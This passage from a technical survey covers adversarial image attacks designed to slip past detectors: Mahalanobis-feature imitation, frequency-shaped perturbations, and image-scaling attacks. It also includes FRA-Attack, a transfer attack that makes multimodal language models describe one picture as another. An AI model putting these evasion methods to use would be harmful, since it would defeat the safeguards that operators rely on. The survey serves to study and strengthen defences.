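(1 − p) · (wᵢ₀ − wᵢ₁),

where p is the probability of class 1 and the two w's are the weights that connect the feature to each class. If the weights are 0.2 and 0.5, the gradient is −0.3 · (1 − p). It stays negative for as long as p is below 1, so every step tries to raise the feature, however high it already is. Nothing in the loss pulls it back to a normal value. With more than two classes, this holds only for features whose weight is largest for the target class.

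Their remedy is an extra term that can be added to most existing attacks. For each layer, they describe the features of benign images in the target class as a mixture of normal distributions, which can be pictured as overlapping clouds of points. The attack then minimises

J(x) + Σₗ (λₗ / 2) · (fₗ(x) − μₗ)ᵀ Σₗ⁻¹ (fₗ(x) − μₗ).

J is the usual classification loss, fₗ(x) contains the features at layer l, and λₗ is a weight. μₗ and Σₗ are the mean and covariance matrix of the cloud that best fits the image at that layer. The added term is a weighted sum of squared Mahalanobis distances, so the attack minimises almost the same quantity that the Mahalanobis detector measures.

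The tests used photographs of the retina, chest X-rays and three-dimensional brain scans, with a budget of only 1/256. Each detector had learned from examples of the ordinary attack. The table gives the AUC for PGD without and with the extra term:

| | Retina | Chest X-ray | Brain scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.99 → 0.73 | 1.00 → 0.82 | 1.00 → 0.62 |
| LID | 1.00 → 0.73 | 1.00 → 0.49 | 1.00 → 0.49 |
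| Mahalanobis distance | 1.00 → 0.04 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 |
| Attack success with the extra term | 99.5% | 90.9% | 100% |

Three other base attacks gave similar results. The AUCs for kernel density and LID always fell from at least 0.98 to below 0.80, apart from the 0.82 in the table. The Mahalanobis AUC fell below 0.10 except with the Carlini-Wagner loss, where it was 0.33 on retinal images and 0.22 on X-rays.

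Kernel density's AUC of 0.82 on the X-rays is still useful to a defender, since it caught half of the hidden PGD images at a false positive rate of 10 percent. On the retinal images, where its AUC was 0.73, it caught 13 percent.

Yao and colleagues describe their attacker as unaware of the detector, which is accurate in that the attack never uses a detector's parameters. But the attacker minimises Mahalanobis distance at every layer, which clearly prepares for detectors that look for outliers. The detectors were not trained to recognise this attack, because their training data contained no hidden examples.

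The method works much less well on ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, with eight times the budget, the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.30 for kernel density but only from 0.91 to 0.83 for Mahalanobis distance. Yao and colleagues explain the difference with a stress test that used a tiny perturbation to push features as far as possible. The features of medical images moved much further than those of photographs. This makes ordinary attacks on medical images easy to detect, but it also gives an attacker more freedom to imitate benign features.

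The attack also becomes weaker when the attacker has to use a surrogate model. Yao and colleagues trained a surrogate with the same design and training data as the target, and raised the perturbation budget to 4/256. For a ResNet-50 on retinal images, the extra term cut the Mahalanobis detector's AUC from 1.00 to 0.09, but it also cut the attack's success rate from 83 to 68 percent. On X-rays, the AUC fell only from 0.95 to 0.86, and the success rate fell from 86 to 76 percent.

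### Choosing what to imitate

*LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) uses a loss much like that of Sabour and colleagues, but the target can be any set of feature values, so the attacker could aim at the average of a class instead of a real image. According to the survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), later work aligned features with a target class mainly to make attacks transfer better rather than to evade detectors.

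Yao and colleagues compared several targets on the retinal images, using BIM with a budget of 1/256:

| What the attack aims at | Kernel density AUC | LID AUC | Mahalanobis AUC | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random guide image | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 100% |
| High kernel density | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 100% |
| Clouds of benign features at every layer | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.06 | 99.5% |

Optimising for kernel density was the best way to evade the kernel density detector, but it hardly helped against the other two detectors. Imitating a single guide image did little better against those two. Yao and colleagues argue that medical images differ too much in their backgrounds and diseased areas for a small perturbation to make one image's features match a particular guide's in every layer. A cluster of benign features is an easier target, because the adversarial image's features can lie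 anywhere near its centre.

The number of clouds per layer made little difference on retinal images. The Mahalanobis AUC was 0.06 with one cloud and 0.08 with 64, while the LID AUC was 0.82 with one and 0.78 with 64. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from pulling the features back towards an average rather than from modelling benign images in detail.

Using the benign image closest in feature space as the guide to imitate, instead of a random one, lowered the success rate from 100 to 81.5 percent on retinal images and from 94.8 to 53.1 percent on X-rays. A likely reason is that the closest guide in another class sits near the class boundary, so an attack that falls slightly short leaves the image correctly classified. It is unclear how well this choice hides the image from detectors. The published AUCs for the closest guide on retinal images are identical to those for a random guide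 on X-rays for all five detectors, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

These medical experiments provide little evidence about which class to imitate, since two of the three datasets have only two classes. Sabour and colleagues took guide images from many classes, and their adversarial images nearly always received the guide's label, so an attacker may have a fairly free choice of class with large photographs. A class with widely scattered features might hide an adversarial image better than a compact one, but none of these experiments tested that.

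### When features look too normal

An AUC of 0.04 means that the detector gives a random adversarial image a lower score than a random benign one 96 percent of the time. If the defender reversed the score, the AUC would be 0.96, so the detector still separates the two kinds of image far better than guessing would.

An attack that imitates benign features can pull an adversarial image's features closer to the benign average than those of benign images, which rarely sit at the average. Suppose a layer has 100 features that follow a normal distribution across benign images. The squared Mahalanobis distances of benign images from the average then have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 14. An ordinary adversarial image might score 300, and one that imitates benign features might score 40. A detector that rejects only scores above 125 accepts the second image, even though its score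 is more than four standard deviations below the benign mean.

A **two-sided test** rejects scores that are too low or too high, so it can catch both kinds of attack, whereas reversing the score would let ordinary attacks through again. However, the defender has to divide the permitted false positives between the two ends, which makes the test somewhat weaker at each.

The logit results contain the same clue, since the retrained detector flagged only 1.7 percent of the adversarial images at a threshold where it flagged 5 percent of benign ones. Neither Hosseini and colleagues nor Yao and colleagues report a two-sided test.

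An attacker who expects a two-sided test can aim for a typical score instead of the lowest possible one. Carlini and Wagner already did something similar when they attacked kernel density, aiming only for the median density of the training images. A low AUC in one experiment therefore doesn't mean a two-sided test would stop the next attack.

*Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) considers an attack that generates intermediate features with a variational autoencoder, a kind of autoencoder that can also produce new data. These features overlap heavily with benign ones, so they are hard to detect by testing the raw features. The proposed detector passes them through an autoencoder trained on benign features, then measures how unusual their compressed form is and how much the rebuilt features differ from the originals.

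### Large changes that keep the label

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) puts the Mahalanobis distance directly into the attack loss to reverse the usual definition of an adversarial example. The attack changes images so much that people can no longer recognise them, yet the classifier keeps its original, correct label. *Mimic and Fool* (2019) had earlier built similar images by giving a blank or unrelated picture the features of another image.

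Borji's attack keeps the perturbation *above* a minimum L2 distance and minimises

CE(x′, y) + λ · d(x′),

where CE is the classification loss for the original label y and d is the Mahalanobis distance in the last hidden layer. In the main test, on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the L2 distance was about 12. Spread evenly over the image, that is a change of about 55 out of 255 to every value. In a pilot with five people, recognition fell from 85 percent on unaltered images to 9 percent at this level.

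Without the distance term, the Mahalanobis detector caught every image at a false positive rate of 5 percent. With λ = 0.001 it caught none, and the classifier still gave all of them the original label. Success stayed at 99 percent or more up to λ = 0.02, but fell to 77 percent at 0.05 and 11 percent at 1.

The attack also evaded a detector that Borji had fitted on separate data, so the attacker does not need the detector's exact parameters. This result is not very surprising, because both detectors used features from the same network, and two large samples of the same kind of images should give similar feature averages and covariances. Changing the layer made more difference. A Mahalanobis detector on an earlier layer still caught 22 percent of the images until Borji included that layer in the loss too.

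One of Borji's detectors, which used a separate covariance matrix for each class, caught none of the altered images when its threshold was set on data not used to fit it. Borji had set the threshold on the same images used to fit the detector. With that threshold, it flagged every altered image, but also 77 percent of new benign images.

This experiment is weak evidence about ordinary adversarial examples, because an ordinary attack has to move the features out of the original class while still passing the detector. Borji's attack is designed to keep the classifier's original label, so it can move the features towards the original class, and fooling a person does not conflict with passing the detector. The detection rate of zero was below the false positive rate, which also suggests that the features had become too normal. A two-sided test might have caught this.

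### A two-sided test on graph models

Kumar and Mishra (2026) used a two-sided test in *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation*. Their models convert graphs (networks of linked items, such as scientific papers and their citations) from different fields into a common set of features. The detector learns the distribution of these features in benign inputs and rejects inputs that are too unusual or too typical.

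They gave the attacker a penalty for unusual features and varied its weight λ. Here, success is the share of the model's accuracy that the attack destroys. The results for two of the models were:

| GraphAny: λ | Success | AUC | GFT: λ | Success | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 1.00 | 0 | 48% | 1.00 |
| 0.005 | 12% | 0.54 | 0.05 | 58% | 0.87 |
| 0.01 | 6% | 0.60 | 0.2 | 38% | 0.88 |
| 0.02 | 3% | 0.72 | 1 | 23% | 0.88 |
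| 0.05 | 1% | 0.75 | 5 | 18% | 0.88 |

On GraphAny, the attack came close to evading the detector only when its success fell by two-thirds. A heavier penalty made the attack easier to detect again, as happens when features overshoot and become too typical. On GFT, the detector's AUC stayed at or above 0.87 at every penalty tested.

Kumar and Mishra also tried an attack that, much like that of Yao and colleagues, pushes features into the dense region of a wrong class. On GraphAny, the attack evaded a detector that compares inputs with individual classes, but it fooled the model only 1.5 percent of the time. On GFT, it fooled the model 66 percent of the time and also evaded the class-based detector. The two-sided test, which compares an input with all benign inputs together, still detected it, with an AUC of 0.85. Kumar and Mishra conclude that no attack both fooled the model and evaded this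 test.

That conclusion depends on what counts as escaping detection. A detector with an AUC of 0.87 can still miss many attacks at a realistic threshold. If the scores of benign and attacked inputs followed normal distributions with equal spread, it would catch only about 48 percent of attacks at a false positive rate of 5 percent, and a detector with an AUC of 0.85 would catch about 43 percent. An attacker who succeeds 58 or 66 percent of the time might accept those detection rates.

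The result may not carry over to image classifiers either. The attack on GFT altered the model's internal features directly, and Kumar and Mishra had no real input that would produce the altered features. The features of both models also vary in only a few independent ways, about five for GraphAny and three for GFT. On ZeroG, a text-based model with about 73 such ways, the detector's AUC against the ordinary attack was only 0.66, and it caught 8 percent of attacked inputs at a false positive rate of 5 percent. Adding the penalty raised the two-sided AUC to 0.92, so an attacker on that model would do better not to imitate benign features.

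## Placing the changes in the frequency spectrum

An attacker can also choose which frequencies a perturbation uses. In the earlier two-by-two example, a uniform change and a checkerboard had the same size under every norm, but averaging the block kept the uniform change and erased the checkerboard. People tend to overlook changes in fine detail, so high frequencies suit an attacker who is worried about human viewers. Low frequencies are a better choice when the attacker expects the image to be compressed or blurred, or doesn't know which model will process it. A newer approach gives the perturbation the same spectrum as the photograph, so that no frequency band stands out.

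### Hiding changes in fine detail

**SSAH** changes the detail of an image while keeping its coarse content almost fixed. It combines a feature-space attack with a wavelet penalty (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2022, *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*).

The feature-space attack needs no class labels. It takes a batch of photographs and compares their features by the cosine of the angle between them. For an altered image x′, let s be its similarity to its own original and t its similarity to the photograph in the batch that it resembles least. The attack minimises

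max(α·s − β·t, 0), where α = max(s − m, 0) and β = max(1 + m − t, 0).

The margin m is normally 0.2. If s is 0.95 and t is 0.10, the weights are 0.75 and 1.10, and the loss is about 0.60. Once s falls to 0.4 and t rises to 0.2, the weights are 0.2 and 1.0, the loss is 0, and the attack stops changing the features. Each weight shrinks as its similarity approaches the desired value, which avoids unnecessary changes.

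The wavelet penalty is

λ · ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₁,

where the bars with a 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. The function φ splits the image with the Haar wavelet, the simplest kind, discards the three high-frequency parts and rebuilds the picture from the low-frequency part. In effect, it replaces every block of two by two pixels with its average. Adding 1 to all four pixels of a block therefore costs 4λ. Adding a checkerboard costs nothing, and neither does brightening the left column while darkening the right by the same amount.

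Luo and colleagues compared SSAH with other attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. FID, a standard score for generated images, compares the features that Inception v3 computes for the altered and original pictures, and lower scores are better.

| Attack | Success rate | L2 (probably squared) | Low-frequency change (probably squared) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.98% | 54.97 | 17.41 | 45.51 |
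| Carlini-Wagner | 99.27% | 1.51 | 0.67 | 12.14 |
| PerC-AL | 98.78% | 4.35 | 1.59 | 11.56 |
| SSAH without the wavelet penalty | 98.56% | 2.34 | 1.05 | 4.63 |
| SSAH | 98.01% | 1.81 | 0.06 | 3.90 |

The two distance columns probably list squared distances. PGD had a budget of 8/255, which allows an L2 distance of at most about 12.2 on a 224 by 224 pixel image, so its values of 54.97 and 17.41 are too large to be unsquared. The square root of PerC-AL's 4.35 is also close to the 2.05 that Li and colleagues measured for the same attack.

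The wavelet penalty nearly eliminated the low-frequency change, as expected, because it penalises that change directly. The drop in FID from 4.63 to 3.90 is better evidence that the penalty helps, because SSAH does not optimise FID. PerC-AL, which optimises colour difference, did better than SSAH on that measure, scoring 90.6 against 124.3 (lower is better).

It is less clear that the penalty measures what people notice. In the earlier SSIM example, brightening a flat grey block by 8 hardly lowered the score, while a checkerboard of the same strength halved it. SSAH's penalty ranks the two changes in the opposite order, giving 32λ for the brightening and 0 for the checkerboard. Luo and colleagues relied on scores and example pictures and did not test human viewers. The largest change SSAH makes in each image is only about 3 out of 255 on average, so viewers might miss the changes whichever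 measure better matches what people notice.

Luo and colleagues tested SSAH against hardened networks and bit-depth reduction, but not against a detector. One hardened network kept only 4.9 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100 under SSAH, compared with 25.0 percent under the Carlini-Wagner attack. A second network, hardened with a method called TRADES, resisted SSAH much better. Its accuracy fell from 56.9 to 49.2 percent, a slightly smaller drop than Carlini-Wagner caused.

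### Removing detail instead of adding noise

**AdvDrop** works like a malicious version of JPEG compression. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *AdvDrop*, divide the picture into blocks of eight by eight pixels and apply the cosine transform, which describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns. A quantisation table q holds a step size for each pattern. The attack rounds every coefficient c to the nearest multiple of its step,

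c′ = q · round(c / q),

and converts the result back into pixels. With a step of 20, a coefficient of 9 becomes 0 and disappears, while one of 37 becomes 40. JPEG uses tables designed around human vision. AdvDrop instead starts with steps of 1 and adjusts them to make the classifier fail.

Rounding makes this search difficult. A small change in a step usually leaves the rounded value on the same multiple, so the gradient gives little information about which steps to change. AdvDrop replaces the rounding function with a smooth curve, which it makes steeper as the attack proceeds until it almost matches ordinary rounding. The attack succeeded 5 percent of the time with ordinary rounding. With the smooth curve, it produced a chosen wrong label 97.2 percent of the time when the steps could grow by only 20, and succeeded 99.95 percent of the time when they could grow by 100.

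The classifier depends mostly on low frequencies, but also on some fine detail. When Duan and colleagues deleted the low frequencies from photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, its accuracy fell to 30 percent. Accuracy was 84.4 percent when they deleted the middle frequencies and 86.5 percent when they deleted the high ones. AdvDrop mostly removes high frequencies, but it selects what to remove so effectively that the classifier nearly always fails.

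Filters designed to remove noise do little to repair an image that has lost information. AdvDrop images still fooled the classifier 80 to 96 percent of the time after each of four filters, including JPEG compression and reduced colour depth. No other attack in the comparison did as well against any of the four. Across a range of JPEG quality settings, compression restored the correct label for fewer than 30 percent of AdvDrop images.

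But the comparison by Duan and colleagues favours AdvDrop. They used its strongest setting, which shrank the image files by 36 percent on average, and gave the attacks with an L-infinity limit a budget of only 4/255. A step of 100 can change a coefficient by up to 50. A change of 50 in one coefficient typically changes each of the block's 64 pixels by about 6 out of 255, and each block has 64 coefficients. In tests by Luo and colleagues, AdvDrop's squared L2 distance was about eight times SSAH's, and its FID was nearly three times as high.

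Duan and colleagues used feature squeezing only as a filter. The feature squeezing detector compares the classifier's output before and after squeezing, so an image that keeps its wrong label has a good chance of passing, though the classifier's probabilities could still shift enough to reveal it. AdvDrop may also leave a trace, because coefficients that cluster at multiples of 20, with gaps in between, are unusual in a photograph that has never been strongly compressed. A detector could look for those gaps, although many ordinary JPEG files would contain similar ones.

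### Low frequencies and transfer

In 2018, Guo and colleagues proposed limiting the search for adversarial examples to low frequencies. According to *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), Sharma and colleagues showed a year later that low-frequency perturbations also work against defended models.

An attacker can restrict almost any attack to low frequencies by transforming the perturbation into cosine coefficients, setting those above a cut-off to zero and transforming it back. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) applies this idea to PGD. Its method, DCT-PGD, can confine the perturbation to any chosen set of cosine patterns.

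Restricting the perturbation to low frequencies helps an attacker who can only query the target, because it leaves fewer numbers to search. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coefficients, and keeping only the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction leaves 28 · 28 · 3 = 2,352. It also helps the perturbation survive blurring, shrinking and JPEG compression.

The usual objection to low-frequency changes is that they are visible. *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020) describes the visual quality of low-frequency adversarial examples as significantly degraded. To improve it, the paper scales the changes at each frequency by the just noticeable difference, an estimate of the smallest change a person can see at that frequency.

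In the survey by Panebianco and colleagues, however, people found SimBA-DCT's low-frequency changes harder to notice than SimBA's. The two findings could both be right, because they compare low-frequency changes with different alternatives. SimBA changes individual pixels, which can stand out as coloured dots, whereas SSAH spreads much smaller changes over edges and textures. A low-frequency perturbation might well be less visible than the dots but more visible than SSAH's changes.

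**FRA-Attack** uses high frequencies to define its objective and low frequencies to compute its steps. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) applies it to multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text. The attack tries to make a model describe one picture as if it were another. It computes the changes on three public image encoders, used as surrogates, and relies on them transferring to the target model.

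An image encoder of this type cuts a picture into patches and computes a list of features for each. FRA-Attack applies a cosine transform along the sequence of patches. The low frequencies then describe what the patches have in common, and the high frequencies describe how they differ. These high frequencies have little to do with fine grain in the pixels. The attack tries to match the strongest high-frequency components of both pictures, along with a summary feature of the whole image.

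The low-pass part does concern the pixels. Before each step, the attack transforms the gradient into cosine coefficients and multiplies each one by

(1 − d)^1.5,

where d runs from 0 for the constant pattern to 1 for the highest frequency. A coefficient halfway along keeps about 35 percent of its strength, and one at d = 0.9 keeps about 3 percent. Yuan and colleagues argue that the high frequencies of a gradient mostly reflect quirks of the surrogate, which other models do not share. The final perturbation still contains some high frequencies, because the attack then takes the sign of the accumulated gradient, and this turns smooth slopes into sharp steps.

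The table gives success rates on 1,000 pairs of pictures with a budget of 16/255. An attack counts as successful if another language model compares the descriptions of the altered picture and the target picture and rates their similarity above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack-V2, the best earlier attack | 37.9% | 64.5% | 47.5% |
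| FRA-Attack | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| Without the low-pass filter | 39.0% | 72.7% | 53.1% |
| Without the high-frequency features | 38.7% | 74.0% | 48.1% |

The low-pass filter helped on two of the three models and slightly hurt on Gemini. Its effect depends heavily on its strength. In a smaller test with 100 pairs and six models, the average success rate was 62.8 percent without a filter, 69.0 percent with the exponent of 1.5, and 57.0 percent with an exponent of 2.5. Suppressing high frequencies too strongly made transfer worse than not filtering.

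A label check that compares descriptions from two models would stop many of these images, but not all. The share of pairs on which both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 followed the target picture must be between 21 and 44.5 percent.

FRA-Attack also needs a large perturbation. Its average success rate on the three models was 60 percent at 16/255, 28.3 percent at 8/255 and 4 percent at 4/255. The main experiments did not include a detector.

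An attack that relies on any fixed part of the spectrum may transfer less well. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Attacks via Frequency-Consistent Regularization* reports that an attack can depend too much on particular spectral patterns of the surrogate, which makes its images less effective on other models.

### Matching the spectrum of the photograph

Photographs have strong low frequencies and weak high ones, so the same amount of noise is far more conspicuous at high frequencies. Suppose that an image has magnitudes of 1,000, 100 and 10 in its low, middle and high bands:

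| Band | Image | Flat noise | Change | Matched noise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 20 | 2% |
| Middle | 100 | 10 | 10% | 2 | 2% |
| High | 10 | 10 | 100% | 0.2 | 2% |

The matched noise is slightly larger overall, with an L2 norm of about 20 compared with 17 for the flat noise. But the flat noise is as strong as the image in the high band, while the matched noise never exceeds 2 percent of the image's strength.

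**IFAP** (Input-Frequency Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation) follows this principle. Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda of Doshisha University in Japan published it in December 2025. Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026) explains that the method first creates a perturbation from the model's gradients and then shapes it in the cosine spectrum. An envelope taken from the input image's spectrum guides the perturbation's strength at each frequency. Earlier frequency attacks usually apply the same mask to every image, whereas this envelope is different for a photograph of gravel and one of a clear sky.

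Yoshida and Okuda also introduced a score called frequency cosine similarity, which compares the shape of the noise's spectral profile with that of the image and ignores their overall size. For the three bands in the table, the score would be 1 for the matched noise and about 0.64 for the flat noise. IFAP should score well almost by design, so its results on structural and textural similarity are more informative. Doshisha University reports that IFAP clearly outperformed existing methods on both in tests on pictures of house numbers, general objects, terrain and fabrics.

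The perturbations also survived JPEG compression and blurring better than those of other attacks, as expected if most of the perturbation is in the low frequencies, where most of the photograph's content is. The university's account mentions no test against a detector, although it gives filters that check for unusual frequency patterns as a reason for developing the method. A perturbation that survives blurring can still be detectable, since SimBA-DCT's low-frequency changes were easier to find in the spectrum than SimBA's.

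IFAP might evade a detector that checks only the magnitudes of an image's frequencies, such as the simplest one by Harder and colleagues. But their stronger detectors examine the spectra of a network's feature maps, which IFAP is not designed to match. Matching a whole image's spectrum also doesn't control where the changes appear, so some could still fall on a smooth area.

### Are adversarial perturbations mainly high-frequency?

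Many defences assume that adversarial changes are concentrated in high frequencies. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) tested several attacks, including PGD, the fast gradient sign method and SimBA, on 200 CIFAR-10 images and found that all of them mostly changed the middle and high frequencies. *MANI-Pure* (2025) finds that common attacks concentrate their perturbations in high frequencies, although the exact distribution varies by attack.

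Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure the change. The 2020 study divides the change in each cosine coefficient by the original coefficient. By that measure, the flat noise in the table above is a hundred times as strong in the high band as in the low band, although it has the same magnitude in both. A perturbation spread evenly across frequencies would therefore appear to be high-frequency.

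Using the total energy instead (the sum of the squared changes) creates a different problem. The Haar wavelet splits an image into four parts of equal size, one low-frequency and three high-frequency. Noise spread evenly over the spectrum therefore has 75 percent of its energy in the high-frequency parts.

The results of Luo and colleagues allow a fairer comparison. If both of their distance columns report squared distances, dividing the low-frequency change by the total change gives the share of the change's energy at low frequencies. This share would be 25 percent if the energy were spread evenly across all frequencies.

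| Attack | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32% | 27% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 44% | 28% |
| SSAH | 3% | 12% |

On CIFAR-10, the two ordinary attacks spread their energy almost evenly across frequencies. On ImageNet, they favoured low frequencies, although more than half of the energy was in the high-frequency parts. Only SSAH, which penalises low-frequency changes, is clearly a high-frequency attack.

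The difference between the datasets fits the main conclusion of *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*. As Zhang and colleagues summarise it, the spectrum of adversarial examples depends on the dataset, and the examples are neither high-frequency nor low-frequency. The spectrum also depends on the model. *Appendix for LEA2* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2023) describes standard, weakly robust and robust models for an attack that combines non-overlapping vulnerable frequency regions.

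Zhang and colleagues tried to settle the question with wavelet packets, which repeatedly split both the low- and high-frequency halves of an image. Three rounds of splitting give eight bands. They compared benign images with versions altered by PGD or the fast gradient sign method, and found some of the lowest similarities in what they call the high-frequency components of low-frequency bands. They then built a query-based attack that combines such bands with the lowest-frequency band. It succeeded 99 percent of the time on average across three datasets and three models, more often than attacks restricted to a single part of the spectrum.

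The attack works, but the paper's account of where the changes fall in the spectrum is doubtful, partly because it relies on the cosine similarity between the benign and altered images within each band. That similarity falls fastest where the image has little content. In the earlier example, random noise with equal power at every frequency would give a similarity above 0.999 in the low band and about 0.71 in the high band.

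The names of the bands are also misleading. A row of pixels that alternates between +1 and −1 has the highest possible frequency. The first high-pass filter subtracts neighbours in pairs and gives a constant 2, 2, 2 and so on, up to scaling, so the next split puts the result in the "low" half. One of the two bands that Zhang and colleagues single out comes from this low half of the high-frequency band, so it contains some of the highest frequencies in the original image despite its name.

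The relative change may still be the most useful measure for a detector. A detector receives only the altered image, and a perturbation is easiest to find where the photograph has little content to hide it. Ordinary perturbations can therefore stand out at high frequencies even when much of their energy lies elsewhere.

### Purifying some frequencies more than others

Diffusion purification adds noise to an incoming image to drown out any perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. Ordinary purification adds the same amount of noise at every frequency. *MANI-Pure* argues that noise strong enough to drown out high-frequency perturbations also damages the low frequencies that carry the picture's meaning. It instead adapts the noise to the spectrum, adding more at frequencies where perturbations are likely.

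Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, start from a similar problem, that a purifier often damages normal content when the perturbation's distribution over the pixels is unknown. They therefore split the image into its amplitude and phase spectra and examine the damage to each.

Both approaches depend on knowing which frequencies an attack has left mostly intact. A purifier that preserves the low frequencies should work well against SSAH, whose perturbation is almost entirely in the high frequencies. It would work less well against a low-frequency attack, because it would preserve much of the perturbation too. IFAP would be a particularly useful test, since its perturbation is strongest at the frequencies where the photograph is strongest.

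### Identifying the type of attack from its spectrum

*TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) uses the spectrum to decide how to process an image. Training a network to resist pixel noise can make it worse at resisting colour changes, and vice versa. Xie and colleagues observed that the two kinds of attack have clearly different spectra. Attacks with a norm limit put most of their energy at higher frequencies, while an attack called ACE shifts colours smoothly across the picture and so mainly changes low frequencies.

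TaFD works in two stages:

- During training, it calculates the average spectral statistics of each known attack, such as the share of energy in each band for brightness and for colour. It groups similar attacks into six threat types and trains a small network to recognise the type from the image.
- Special layers in the main classifier then use the predicted type. They weight the frequencies of the image's features accordingly and pass the result to a set of filters trained for that type.

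TaFD never rejects an image, so it is a hardened classifier and has no evasion rate. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-34, it classified an average of 31.9 percent of adversarial images correctly over seven attacks, compared with 25.6 percent for the best rivals. TaFD did worse than a rival called RAMP against a strong version of PGD with an L-infinity limit (13.6 versus 25.5 percent), but better against ACE (37.4 versus 2.9 percent).

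The frequency processing accounts for less of the gain than one might expect from the name "Threat-aware Frequency Decoupling". The average was 29.4 percent with separate filters for each threat type but no frequency processing, and 26.0 percent without any recognition of threat types.

Xie and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack with full knowledge of the system. It minimised

L(x′) + λ · T(x′),

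where L rewards a wrong label and T rewards a wrong threat type. As λ rose, the network that recognises threat types became much less accurate. For the L-infinity attack and for ReColorAdv, which remaps the colours of an image, its accuracy fell almost to zero. It remained high for ALA, an attack that changes only lightness, even at λ = 10. Xie and colleagues explain that ALA can make only low-frequency changes, so it has little freedom to imitate the spectrum of another attack.

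Misleading this network did not help the attacker. As λ increased, the main classifier's accuracy rose for some of the seven attacks and fell for none. Xie and colleagues suggest that a perturbation reshaped to look like another type loses some of its strength and is then processed by filters trained to resist that type. They also point to a conflict between the gradients of the two goals.

That conflict makes the test weaker than it looks. An attacker on TaFD needs only a wrong label, and a wrong threat type helps only if it makes a wrong label easier to reach. The weighted sum rewards a wrong threat type even when it does not help, which wastes perturbation in the way Bryniarski and colleagues described. A stronger test would try each of the six threat types in turn and keep the one that caused the main classifier to make the most mistakes.

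The result is more worrying for a detector that relies on the spectrum alone. Within its normal budget, the L-infinity attack could change its spectrum enough to be misidentified almost every time. This made the attack less effective against the classifier, but the experiment does not show how much less effective an attack would have to be to pass as a *benign* image, because TaFD's threat types describe only attacks.

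## Images that become adversarial after resizing or compression

A detector and a classifier do not always receive the same image. Most classifiers accept only one input size, so larger images must be shrunk first, and many services also compress them. If the detector checks the original file, an attacker can try to make an image that becomes adversarial only when it is shrunk or compressed.

The detector can compute features of the correct class from the original file, while the classifier computes different ones from the smaller copy. The attacker therefore doesn't have to imitate the features of another class.

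### Hiding one picture inside another

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, introduced a forerunner of this idea, the image-scaling attack. In one of their examples, people see a sheep in a picture of 672 by 224 pixels, but a standard program shrinks it to a 224 by 224 picture of a wolf. Given a large source picture S and a small target picture T, the attack solves

minimise ‖d‖² subject to ‖scale(S + d) − T‖∞ ≤ ε.

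Here ε limits how much the shrunken image may differ from the target, not the size of the perturbation d. Xiao and colleagues set ε to 1 percent of the full brightness range.

The attack works because many programs ignore most of a picture's pixels when they shrink it, as Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) explain in *Adversarial Preprocessing*. If a program shrinks a picture by a factor of β in each direction and computes each new pixel from a σ by σ window of old ones, it uses at most a fraction (σ/β)² of the original pixels. With β = 4 and σ = 1, that is one pixel in 16.

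If a program shrinks a row of four pixels with the values 100, 100, 20 and 100 to a single pixel, the result is 20 if it reads only the third pixel and 80 if it averages all four. An attacker who knows which pixels the program reads can replace only those pixels in a picture of a sheep, so that the resized picture shows a wolf.

The attacker needs to know the scaling method and the input size, but nothing about the classifier. The classifier labels the small version correctly, since a person looking at it would see a wolf too. Xiao and colleagues hid an image of a sheep in each of 935 pictures of other things and submitted them to four commercial image services. Three of the services labelled every picture a sheep or a goat.

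Whether people notice the hidden picture depends on the software that shrinks the image. Quiring and colleagues showed attack images to 36 people. When the attack targeted OpenCV or TensorFlow and the image was shrunk by a factor of more than 5, participants missed most of the hidden pictures. They always spotted the hidden picture when the attack targeted Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods. Pillow computes each output pixel from a window of source pixels that widens as the shrinking factor grows, so the attacker has to change many more pixels. Quiring and colleagues also recommend area scaling, which averages every pixel in the window.

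### Detecting the hidden picture

Xiao and colleagues suggested comparing the colours of a picture before and after shrinking. In their wolf example, the similarity of the brightness histograms was 0.50, against 0.96 for the unaltered sheep. Kim, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Decamouflage*, found that colour histograms did not reliably separate attack images from benign ones. They built a detector from three other checks and let the majority decide:

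- The rescaling check shrinks the picture, enlarges it again and computes the mean squared difference from the original. Benign pictures averaged about 219, and the threshold was 1,715.
- The filtering check keeps only the darkest pixel in each small neighbourhood, which tends to bring out the hidden picture, and compares the result with the original.
- The spectrum check counts bright points near the centre of the Fourier spectrum. In the images that Kim and colleagues used to set the threshold, 99.3 percent of benign pictures had only one such point, while 98.2 percent of attack images had more.

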